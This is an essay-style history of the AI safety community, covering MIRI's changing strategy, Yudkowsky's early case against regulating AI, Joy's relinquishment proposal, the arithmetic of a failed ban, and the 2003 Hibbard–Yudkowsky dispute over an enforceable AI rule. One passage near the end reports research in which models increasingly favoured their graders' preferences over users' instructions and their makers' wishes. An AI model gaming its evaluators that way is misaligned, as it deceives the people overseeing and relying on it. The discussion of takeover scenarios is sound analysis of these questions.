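# Technical solutionism and the late turn to governance in the AI safety community

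## The AI safety community and the idea of a technical answer

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, donors and companies who think artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, and who try to prevent one. It grew out of internet mailing lists in the 1990s. For most of its history, its best-known members sought an engineering solution. They thought somebody had to work out how to build a safe superhuman AI, then build it before anybody else built a dangerous one. Laws and treaties had little place in this plan. By the mid-2020s, some of the same people were asking governments to halt the work by international agreement.

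Technical solutionism is one name for the AI safety community's earlier attitude. Whether the name is fair depends on what people in the community believed, what they did about policy, and how far they have since changed their minds.

### Superintelligence, alignment and governance

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. The idea that it could arrive suddenly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could begin a process of self-improvement in which each machine designs a better successor. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), added simpler reasons to expect speed,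 including that an AI can take on extra hardware and that transistors run much faster than neurons. *The Problem* gives the example of the board game Go, where programs took about a year to go from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in so short a time that nobody outside the project responsible can react. The first project to get there would settle the outcome, and no court or inspector could step in afterwards. In a slow takeoff, institutions could watch the technology go wrong in small ways and respond. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff speed for years, expected a more gradual process.

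Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Yudkowsky's early name for the goal was Friendly AI, a self-improving AI built to be benevolent and stay that way. AI governance covers the laws, treaties, institutions, standards and norms that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. For example, a training method that reliably gives a system the intended goals would be a result in alignment, while a law requiring every company to use that method, enforced by inspectors, would be governance.

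### The mailing lists, the institutes and what came after

The Extropians mailing list began in 1991. Its members were mostly transhumanists, people who hope that technology will overcome biological limits such as ageing and death, and they discussed cryonics, uploaded minds, molecular machines and AI. Yudkowsky launched a second list, SL4, in 2000. The two lists attracted many people who later became influential, including Hanson, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bostrom's future colleague Anders Sandberg, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the investor Peter Thiel. They argued about Friendly AI years before it appeared in academic books.

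Also in 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For years it did little beyond support Yudkowsky's own research. Thiel gave it $100,000 in February 2006, and it began to grow. Between 2006 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote near-daily essays on reasoning, which led to the group blog LessWrong, whose readers became known as rationalists. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and people now use the abbreviation MIRI for its whole history.

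The academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed from its founding in 2005. Bostrom had already introduced the community's central concept, existential risk, which he defined as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute closed on 16 April 2024, with a statement blaming growing "administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty it belonged to. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) calls the final report an epitaph.

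As late as March 2012, these were the only two major research institutes that worked largely on existential risk. So a claim about what "the field" believed before then is mostly about two groups whose leading figures had known each other online since the 1990s.

Most of the money and staff arrived later. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, campaigns on policy and makes grants to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became a leading funder. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The laboratories DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) are in an odd position, because they employ alignment researchers while building the systems that the rest of the community fears.

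### What technical solutionism means

The Silicon Valley critic Evgeny Morozov popularised the word "solutionism" in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. The book's central charge, as quoted in the interview *The Folly of Technological Solutionism* from the same year, is that technologists recast matters such as politics, public health and policing as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". Morozov told the interviewer, Natasha Dow Schüll, that he found the word late, while reading about urban planning, and used it to replace the duller "silicon mentality". *The Imperfectionist*, in The New Atlantis, explains that architects and planners had used "solutionism" to describe a taste for monumental, narrow-minded answers to complex and contested problems.

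In a talk transcribed as Morozov and Myers's *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Morozov described a kitchen bin with a smartphone in its lid that photographs the rubbish each time the lid closes. Strangers paid online judge whether the household has recycled correctly, and their verdict goes to Facebook, where friends compete for points. The bin may well increase recycling, but Morozov objected that its designers had stopped asking people to recycle because it is right and had started rewarding them as players of a game. Morozov also objected on political grounds, complaining in the interview with Schüll of apps that regulate users "at the expense of laws that regulate industries", and warning in the talk that governments would go easier on a company they had come to see as a solver of big problems. Morozov asked for better ways of telling good technological fixes from bad ones, and called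 the message that social remedies are always better tiresome.

AI safety fits this picture only in part. Morozov, borrowing from the design theorist Michael Dobbins, held that solutionism "presumes rather than investigates the problems" it sets out to solve (quoted in another New Atlantis article). That criticism applies poorly to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who spent years trying to persuade others that their problem existed. But AI safety does resemble solutionism in replacing the question of who may build a dangerous machine, and under what rules, with the question of how to design it.

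Technical solutionism is the view that the decisive part of a social problem is an engineering problem, so that solving it makes political remedies secondary or unnecessary. Many people who work on AI governance think alignment research is necessary, but that alone does not make them solutionists. A solutionist also thinks that little political work will remain once the engineers succeed. Morozov used the word as a reproach, but the view as defined here could be correct about one problem and wrong about another.

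Technical solutionism is often accompanied by three other attitudes that are easily mistaken for it: technological optimism, the belief that nobody can stop technology, and distrust of government. A solutionist about road deaths thinks the answer is a car that cannot crash, after which speed limits and driving tests will hardly matter. The same person might regret that the car was invented, believe that Parliament could have banned it in 1900, and trust the traffic police. An optimist who thinks cars have made life much better may credit seat-belt laws for their safety. Someone who thinks cars were inevitable may dread them and therefore want the state to build pavements quickly. A person who thinks the transport ministry is incompetent may have no more faith in the engineers, and rely entirely on drivers to be considerate.

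In 2001 Yudkowsky held all four attitudes at once, which is why they are hard to separate in the early texts. *Creating Friendly AI* says that most changes are for the good and that society never stands still, and it is scathing about what Congress would do with the subject. MIRI's later history shows that the attitudes can be held separately. Its leaders no longer believe that a technical project could save the situation by itself, and the organisation now wants an international halt. But they are still optimistic about technology, and say that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

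### MIRI's phases

MIRI has changed its plan several times, and its own account of the changes runs roughly as follows.

| Years | Main effort |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | Alignment, at first under the name Friendly AI |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and with clear reasoning |
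| From 2013 | Mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason ("agent foundations"), and help for alignment researchers elsewhere |
| 2017–2020 | Engineering-heavy alignment research |
| 2021–2022 | Regrouping and looking for a better plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications first, with research continuing |

The first row surprises people who know MIRI only for its warnings. MIRI's founders assumed that a mind more intelligent than a human one would also be more moral, so the sooner it arrived the better. Yudkowsky later judged this completely wrong.

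Yudkowsky's fear of AI predates 2003, though, and that year is better read as the one when the organisation's priorities caught up with it. *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length treatment from June 2001 of how to make an AI benevolent, already classed AI as an existential risk. In it, Yudkowsky noted that "badly programmed superintelligence" stood fourth on Bostrom's list of eleven ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, ordered by probability. But he also wanted AI soon, and the same chapter concludes that it would be best to create Friendly AI "shortly after the first point where AI becomes computationally feasible".

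The two fit together because Yudkowsky was comparing risks. People who find every existential risk equally unacceptable, the book argues, may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with a supposed 5% chance of facing none, to the certainty of facing a 20% risk. The first option is far worse, since it ends in disaster about 86% of the time. Yudkowsky believed that AI would come regardless and that laws against it would fail or do harm, so the remaining choice was the order and timing of new technologies. He thought a Friendly AI could help to control other dangerous technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, more than success with those would help to control AI. He also saw delay as dangerous, because faster computers would reduce the genius needed to build an AI but not the genius needed to work out how to make it Friendly.

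The hurry also rested on Yudkowsky's expectation that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If that were true, a careful team would lose almost no time in a race against a careless one, and a technical answer would be decisive while requiring little extra work. This forecast strongly favoured solutionism, but MIRI's later experience went against it. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Despair of finding a technical solution in time was one reason for the change of 2023.

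### Three claims to test

The usual story about this community bundles together three claims, each of which could be true without the others.

One claim is that the field believed the way to safety was to build the right AI first. The evidence for this has to come from what people wrote at the time, and it has to show more than a lack of interest in politics. Programmers and philosophers might neglect legislation because they lack the skill or money to work on it, or have no idea what a useful law would contain, without believing that engineering makes law secondary.

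Another claim, about activity, is that governance was marginal in the field until about 2016. The evidence is papers, posts, jobs and grants, and the hard part is deciding which of these count as governance work. Bostrom's early work on existential risk, for example, has obvious consequences for policy but is not itself about policy.

The third claim is that the field then reversed course. For MIRI the evidence is strong. *The Problem*, its current position statement, lists as a key point that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* says that donations used to lead to alignment papers and have more recently led to technical work on governance and to a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. In a post of the same name a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that a member of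 Congress had held it up in the chamber. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that its governance team had six papers accepted for a single machine-learning workshop in the summer of 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that by September of that year there were bills in both the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI.

But MIRI is only one organisation, and a bill is better evidence of what legislators think than of what researchers think. It is also unclear whether MIRI's shift counts as a reversal. When it made policy its priority in 2023, it continued its alignment research, and it argued for a halt partly because researchers needed more time. Someone who wants a treaty so that engineers can finish the technical work has changed their mind about the schedule, and perhaps about governments, but may still think the decisive part of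 the problem is technical.

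## The early case that regulating AI would fail or do harm

*Creating Friendly AI* ends with a chapter on policy, in which Yudkowsky graded three ways of influencing a dangerous technology. In the section headings, he gave a minus sign to regulation and to relinquishment (giving the technology up altogether), and a plus sign to selective support (speeding up the technology one prefers). The chapter explains why he did not want governments to restrain AI even though he thought it might kill everyone.

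### Vinge, Joy and giving up a technology

The belief that governments could not stop AI is older than MIRI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and thought human extinction was one possible result. He argued that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

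On this argument, a country that forbids AI loses the advantage without removing the danger, so it does better to carry on whatever the others do. Countries sometimes solve such problems by treaty, if each can check that the others are complying, but Vinge did not discuss checking or give historical examples for or against. He did think people could still influence how the change began. One hope was to make humans cleverer through better networks and interfaces instead of building a separate AI. But in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his essay for the magazine Whole Earth Review, Vinge (1993) admitted that he had looked for a clearly safer route in that approach and had not found one.

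Bill Joy thought it was possible to stop developing dangerous technologies. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of computers, because he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. His Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could create things that copy themselves, and that building them would not take the rare materials or large facilities that nuclear weapons do. Joy considered escape into space, which would leave most people behind, and defensive shields, which he thought would be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

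Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because it realised they would be very hard to develop but easy for others to copy. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy called verification difficult but not unsolvable. Inspectors would have to enter companies and computer networks as well as military sites, on a scale nobody had tried. Firms would need new protection for their trade secrets, and engineers would need an ethical code and the courage to report violations. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

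Joy's description of the danger counts against his remedy, though, because inspectors have little to look for if knowledge alone is enough to build the technology. Joy knew that nuclear weapons had been easier to monitor, because inspectors can measure radioactivity, and that an arms race had happened anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a mixed precedent, since it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for well over a decade after signing it.

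The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable. He rejected relinquishment but recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky rejected both relinquishment and legal regulation.

### What a law could check

The argument against regulation is mostly about laws that tell AI projects how to make their systems benevolent. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write such a law that would both guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and allow a court to objectively verify that a project had obeyed it.

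The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check this fairly easily. With more effort, an inspector could also check some of the features Yudkowsky wanted in an AI, such as whether it treats its programmers' statements as evidence. But he thought success also depended on things no inspector could see, including whether the programmers had avoided rationalising when they explained their reasons to the AI. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code built from self-contained parts. Such a law could only force programmers who don't understand the idea to write code that looks modular.

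Yudkowsky expected legislators to choose rules that sounded safe. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory design feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nontamperable", in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He thought people found the absoluteness reassuring, but that such rules were useless, because if an AI that can rewrite itself stops wanting to be Friendly, its makers have already lost. He warned that almost every feature of his own design would look like a loophole to someone who thinks in terms of restraining a hostile machine.

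He argued that without a law, safety would at least benefit from the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. A review board would help only if some leading project was less competent than the board, and it would impose its ideas on all the others. He also worried that making a theory of Friendliness official would stop it from improving.

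The strongest part of this case is that nobody in 2001 could have inspected an AI and certified its goals, and researchers still cannot do so reliably. But courts can check other things, such as whether a company held a licence, ran a required test, reported an accident or built a machine that the law prohibits. Drug regulators, for example, require manufacturers to run trials before selling a drug. An outright ban is simpler in one way, since an inspector has to find the project but does not have to decide whether its AI is benevolent. If nobody can tell a safe AI from an unsafe one, that is a reason to prefer a ban to a design standard, provided that a ban is feasible.

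The demand for a guarantee is also too strict, and it fits badly with the rest of the chapter. Yudkowsky criticised people who could not accept a 20% risk because they wanted no risk. By the same reasoning, a law that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would be worth having, even without a guarantee. To reject such a law, he had to claim that real laws would make matters worse, so his argument depends heavily on his forecast about legislators.

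Yudkowsky based that forecast on the proposals he had heard, before any legislature had seriously tried to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act, passed two decades later in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These rules may be far too weak to prevent a catastrophe, but they do not resemble Asimov's laws, the only kind of requirement Yudkowsky had predicted anyone could practically enforce. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was already disputing Yudkowsky's pessimism about regulation in 2003.

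The claim about bright researchers confuses ability with motive. The people best able to make an AI safe may be in a hurry, or may not believe that it needs to be made safe. Yudkowsky partly recognised this, listing the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary separately from the intelligence needed to build an AI. He also expected the protection to weaken as growing computing power let less able people build one. He wrote that once computing power was abundant, humanity might survive a race between ten first-rank projects, but not between a hundred. He did not discuss a licensing law, which is an obvious way to limit the number of projects.

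Yudkowsky asked why a committee that could not solve the problem of AI would be able to solve the problem of Friendliness. But regulators do not have to be cleverer than the people they regulate, just as an inspector can condemn a bridge without being able to design one.

He supported some forms of governance. He wanted informal pressure on AI projects from people free to judge how well each was doing, and thought lists of design features, test problems and performance measures could help them judge. Such pressure and lists are norms and standards, and a regulator could use the same tests.

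### Whether anyone could decide to stop

Yudkowsky argued that AI would be harder to relinquish than cloning or genetically modified food, which a society can relinquish by keeping them rare. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic". Relinquishing a catalytic technology requires that nobody develop it even once, and he could see no way to achieve that.

He objected to Joy's repeated use of "we", arguing that humanity has no body that can decide to give up AI. If humanity were united enough to do that, he argued, it could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. At best, he thought, most countries would adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of a defiant state, then a faction, then "a lone hacker in a basement", until somebody created it by accident. He wanted advocates of halting progress in computing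 itself to rid the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test case, since those have few or no civilian uses.

He also thought a failed attempt would do harm. A ban would cripple the spread of Friendly AI theory among academics, drive every project out of public view, and give the lead to groups less likely to care about safety. He agreed that a ban would slow AI considerably, but he saw this as a drawback, because AI would then arrive on faster computers and a hard takeoff would be quicker. He doubted that campaigners for relinquishment would plan for failure, or notice if they were making things worse.

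The complaint about "we" is a fair comment on Joy's style, but Joy himself had written that the future would be much less dangerous if humanity could agree on what it wanted. The comparison with hunger is also weak. Ending hunger takes costly action by many people, year after year, while a ban requires those who can build the technology to refrain. Whether that is easier depends on how many people can build it.

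Nuclear weapons are a better test, and the record is discouraging. Joy described the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal at the United Nations for international control of atomic energy, and the US Senate's then-recent rejection of a treaty banning nuclear tests. But the test is harsh, because nuclear states would have to give up weapons they already own and rely on, whereas nobody owned a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's reply to Joy also left out the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which were Joy's best evidence. Those conventions would not have settled the matter, because the world can survive some cheating on a weapons treaty, while Yudkowsky thought a single breach could be fatal with AI.

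Much of the argument therefore depends on the assumption that a lone hacker could build AI. If that takes only a clever idea and an ordinary computer, no ban can hold for long, and lawbreakers are at no disadvantage. But if it takes large teams and vast numbers of specialised chips, a ban deprives lawbreakers of most of what they need, including the published research they would have copied. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2001 that nobody knew how much computing power an AI would require. The leading systems of the 2020s came from a few companies with enormous data centres.

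### The arithmetic of a failed ban

Yudkowsky's two objections to a ban, that it would probably fail and that failure would be costly, can be combined in a small calculation. Let *r* be the risk of existential catastrophe if people build AI carefully and nobody tries to stop them. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to stop AI succeeds, and *f* the risk if the attempt fails. Suppose for now that success removes the risk entirely. Then the total risk of trying is (1 − *p*) × *f*, and trying is the safer choice when

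(1 − *p*) × *f* < *r*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *r*/*f*.

*Creating Friendly AI* sets *p* at 5%, *f* at 90% and *r* at 20%, so trying to stop AI carries a risk of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. With those values of *f* and *r*, an attempt to stop AI is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than 1 − 20/90, or about 78%.

Yudkowsky did not present the figures as estimates, and he did not derive the 90%. But whether a ban is worth attempting depends on the size of the gap between 20% and 90%, which means that a failed ban makes catastrophe four and a half times as likely. If failure left the risk at 20%, even a 1% chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile, setting aside any other downsides.

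| Risk if AI is built carefully (*r*) | Risk after a failed ban (*f*) | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | any chance above zero |
| 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |

The last two rows show how the choice changes when somebody loses confidence in the engineers. A person who thinks that even a careful project has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe should try for a ban with only a slim chance of success. This holds even if their opinion of governments hasn't improved and they still believe that bans usually fail and do harm.

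The formula overstates the case for relinquishment in one respect, because it leaves out the other dangers that a world without AI would still face. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to help with those dangers, and to remove them entirely in his "Sysop Scenario", where it acts as a kind of operating system for the solar system. If a successful ban left a 10% risk from other sources such as nanotechnology, the break-even chance in the book's example would rise from 78% to 87.5%.

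The formula is also unfair because it assumes that a ban either succeeds forever or fails, which leaves out a delay that gives people time to prepare. Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians mailing list, wanted such a delay. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, had announced the first draft of the book there on 18 April and assured readers that it contained the answer to their question. Leitl was not reassured, and by the end of the month he wrote that even a non-negligible chance of disaster made AI a monumentally bad idea, and that people should "just hold the horses until we're ready".

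In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied on 30 April with the same comparison in different numbers. He set a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk against the certainty of a 20% risk. The first option carries a 59.4% risk, almost three times that of the second, and he said Joy had made the mistake of preferring it. But Joy had argued that verification was solvable, so the two disagreed about the chance of success, which arithmetic could not settle. Leitl had also asked whether waiting was too much to ask. Yudkowsky answered that it was, unless Leitl could explain, in as much detail as Yudkowsky had given for the opposite view, why slowing down would reduce the risk.

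The demand was reasonable, but the numbers did not fit what Leitl wanted. Seven months earlier, in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Leitl (2000) had agreed that relinquishment does not work, "at least not sustainably", but he thought speeding up some technologies while inhibiting others might work. The day after Yudkowsky's reply, another member of the list asked what being "ready" meant, and Leitl (2001) gave some of the missing detail in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*.

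For Leitl, being ready meant being less vulnerable. Leitl argued that hardware was improving much faster than human programmers could make use of it, leaving more and more computing power spare. Sooner or later somebody would use artificial evolution to breed an AI, which would spread through the networks and push humans aside. People could keep up only by becoming uploads, minds copied from brains into computers. Because uploading is harder than AI, Leitl concluded that AI had to be delayed until people could upload. Anders Sandberg objected that this argument assumed a sudden jump in software quality, and Leitl (2001) cheerfully admitted in a further reply that it did.

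So Leitl did explain what a delay was for, though his explanation was strange, and he conceded that the first uploads might not wait for everybody else. He did not explain who would impose the delay, or how. Yudkowsky's doubts about enforcement also apply to a temporary halt, but with less force, because it does not have to keep every lone hacker in the world from succeeding forever.

### Choosing what to speed up

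Yudkowsky's own policy was to "pick the technology you like, then try to accelerate it." Its main attraction was that it did not require a minimum level of political power. Each new supporter of a research project helps a little immediately, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little until it is strong enough to pass the law. His institute was already following this policy. It had started a Friendly AI project, was urging other projects to adopt the idea, and was circulating the book as widely as it could.

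Selective support works only if the favoured technology can win without restrictions on its rivals. Vinge had doubted this because he thought rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would leave it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky disagreed. He wanted to build an AI that was benevolent by its own wishes rather than constrained by rules, and he expected Friendliness to add at most a tenth to the work. But if he was right about the tenth, at least nine-tenths of a Friendly AI project's work would be ordinary AI research, and whatever the project published or lost to a rival could speed up careless projects too.

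Nick Bostrom made a similar proposal in *Existential Risks* (2002), but included deliberately slowing some technologies. He defined differential technological development as trying to slow dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, for example, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom cites the draft of Yudkowsky's book and thanks Joy for discussion, so he had heard both sides of the earlier argument.

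On bans, Bostrom mostly sided with Yudkowsky. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance. But he thought imperfect regulation might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little damage, whereas a single release of self-replicating nanobots could destroy everything. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, since humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. The main exception he allowed was if uploading turned out to be the better route, because nanotechnology would make uploading easier.

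But Bostrom took the weakness of bans as a reason for stronger institutions. He recommended a framework for international action, because national laws cannot stop a less scrupulous country from going ahead. He also imagined a case in which a laboratory had just developed advanced nanotechnology, and destructive replicators were much easier to build than a defence against them. He argued that responsible nations should then agree to restrict the technology, monitor its use, and put pressure on countries that refused. If persuasion failed, he thought they should use force before any attack took place.

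He did not apply this reasoning to AI, although it seems to apply there too. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might suddenly end, and gave no reason to think that a defence against one would be easier to build than the superintelligence itself. He seems to have treated AI differently because he expected a good superintelligence to help with everything else. That is a strong reason not to delay, but only if the first superintelligence is likely to be a good one.

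By 2010 Yudkowsky's institute was arguing against restriction more mildly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) again named Joy as someone who wanted global regulation, but argued that AI's enormous benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. The paper left out the foolish legislators and the lone hacker, and "difficult" is much weaker than Yudkowsky's earlier claim that he could see no possible means. The authors also hoped to encourage research on methods for international cooperation, to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

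The main conclusion had not changed. They wrote that the institute's primary approach was to promote Friendly AI because a treaty would be hard to enforce. But that follows only if creating Friendly AI is easier than enforcing a treaty. The paper describes creating Friendly AI as a search through an enormous space of possible minds for one that prefers to be Friendly, guided by human values too complicated for anyone to see by introspection. It does not estimate either approach's chance of success.

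## The 2003 dispute over whether a workable AI rule could be written

On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent two AI mailing lists a critique of Yudkowsky's institute. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued for three weeks about whether a government could make AI safer. By the end Hibbard had drafted a rule that included a specific number, about twenty years before any government adopted a rule based on the same idea.

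Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, attacked the passages of *Creating Friendly AI* that dismiss Congress and rely on the brightest researchers instead. He argued that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas but would publish or sell them, or a government would seize them. The most powerful AIs would then run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" owned by wealthy organisations. He expected AIs to learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to get more of whatever their builders chose to reward. A company would reward its AI for profit, and a government would reward its own for political and military power. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement, working through elected government and an agency with powers of enforcement, could make these organisations build AIs that served everybody.

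The economic part of this forecast was good. Hibbard also thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, which now reads like a description of commercial chatbots.

### Six assumptions about AI

Yudkowsky answered the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He said a real Friendly AI would be able to improve morally, as people and civilisations do, and would represent the whole species. He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI any values at all would also know how to give it fair ones, while anyone who wanted to give it selfish ones would lack the understanding to succeed and would destroy the world by accident. He listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected them all. Hibbard replied on 11 May and denied holding several of them.

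Yudkowsky said Hibbard was assuming that AI morality is an easy problem, so that anyone can make an AI that does anything. Hibbard replied that he had never called it easy. Yudkowsky also said Hibbard was assuming that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe, and Hibbard answered that officials already regulate the design of nuclear plants. Yudkowsky has been right about the state of the science on both points. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, and that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. But the companies do not know either, so regulators' ignorance is a poor reason to leave the decision to them.

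Yudkowsky also thought Hibbard was assuming that an AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and that everyone has roughly the same theory. Power is not strictly proportional to computing resources. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, and the transformer architecture alone cut it about sevenfold. Hibbard had made a weaker claim, that powerful organisations would not be able to keep the essential algorithms from one another, and it has held up well. MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

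The most important assumption was that there would be no hard takeoff, and no "first" AI, because everyone's technology would improve at about the same rate. Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AI, told the lists on 23 May that this was the central issue in the dispute, since regulation and careful review are only relevant if AI arrives gradually. Hibbard, in a reply to Goertzel, Yudkowsky and others, expected a very fast rise eventually, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines.

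So far AI has arrived gradually, with several companies close together, but it is harder to say whether that will continue. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, judged in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was already speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check most of the important parts because Anthropic redacted them. Yudkowsky conceded in 2003 that AIs incapable of rapid self-improvement might be "ordinary politics", so the longer progress stays gradual, the more of the subject he has conceded to Hibbard.

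Yudkowsky said Hibbard believed that AIs are just powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. Hibbard objected to "short-term", but he expected an AI to take on its owner's values. Today's systems mostly do what people ask. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders as reinforcement learning went on. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view that an AI would not do what its owner intended.

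The last assumption was the most complicated. Yudkowsky argued that regulation is worthwhile only if an AI has features that officials can understand and that make a real difference to society. The public and the owners must also want different things from those features, and the conflict must matter more than whatever the public loses by interfering with people more competent than itself. Hibbard's examples were an AI that enriches its owners at everyone else's expense and a military AI that kills a lot of people. MIRI has since moved much closer to Hibbard's view. Scher and colleagues warn that an aligned superintelligence might give its makers unrivalled power, and that perhaps one to ten individuals would control it. If so, the public and the owners would have serious conflicts of interest even if the engineering works. Yudkowsky was guessing about people's character when he assumed that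 nobody wise enough to build a Friendly AI would do anything "so small and mean" with the knowledge.

### The challenge and the draft rule

On 26 May Hibbard set out three policy options. He thought prohibiting AI, as Bill Joy wanted, was technically impossible, and that leaving it unregulated would almost certainly be unsafe. That left regulation, which he called the best of a set of bad alternatives. He did not want it yet, because he thought rules would be counterproductive until some project made a breakthrough. He answered the objection that outlaws would overtake law-abiding projects by arguing that having to hide their computers and staff would slow the outlaws down. He admitted that countries without rules were "a disturbing problem", and hoped that non-democracies would keep disappearing. This was his weakest answer, and the coalition in MIRI's draft has to centre on the United States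 and China.

Yudkowsky replied the same day with a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable," that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to enforce it. The Singularity was Vinge's term for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. This challenge was easier than the one in *Creating Friendly AI*, which had asked for a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed.

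Hibbard answered Yudkowsky on 29 May and began by admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. His rule required human happiness to be the only initial value of any machine that could learn and could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. He defined learning as a change in a machine's responses to inputs over time. He guessed that an *N* of about 10¹⁵ would be low enough to keep anything much more intelligent than a human from escaping the rule. Anyone whose harmless learning program needed more operations per second could apply for an exemption, subject to inspections.

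He proposed two ways of enforcing it. Under the stricter option, all permitted work would be done by a single government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, funded well enough to tempt good designers away from illegal projects. Under the milder option, private projects could obtain licences if they accepted inspectors embedded in their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews in both cases.

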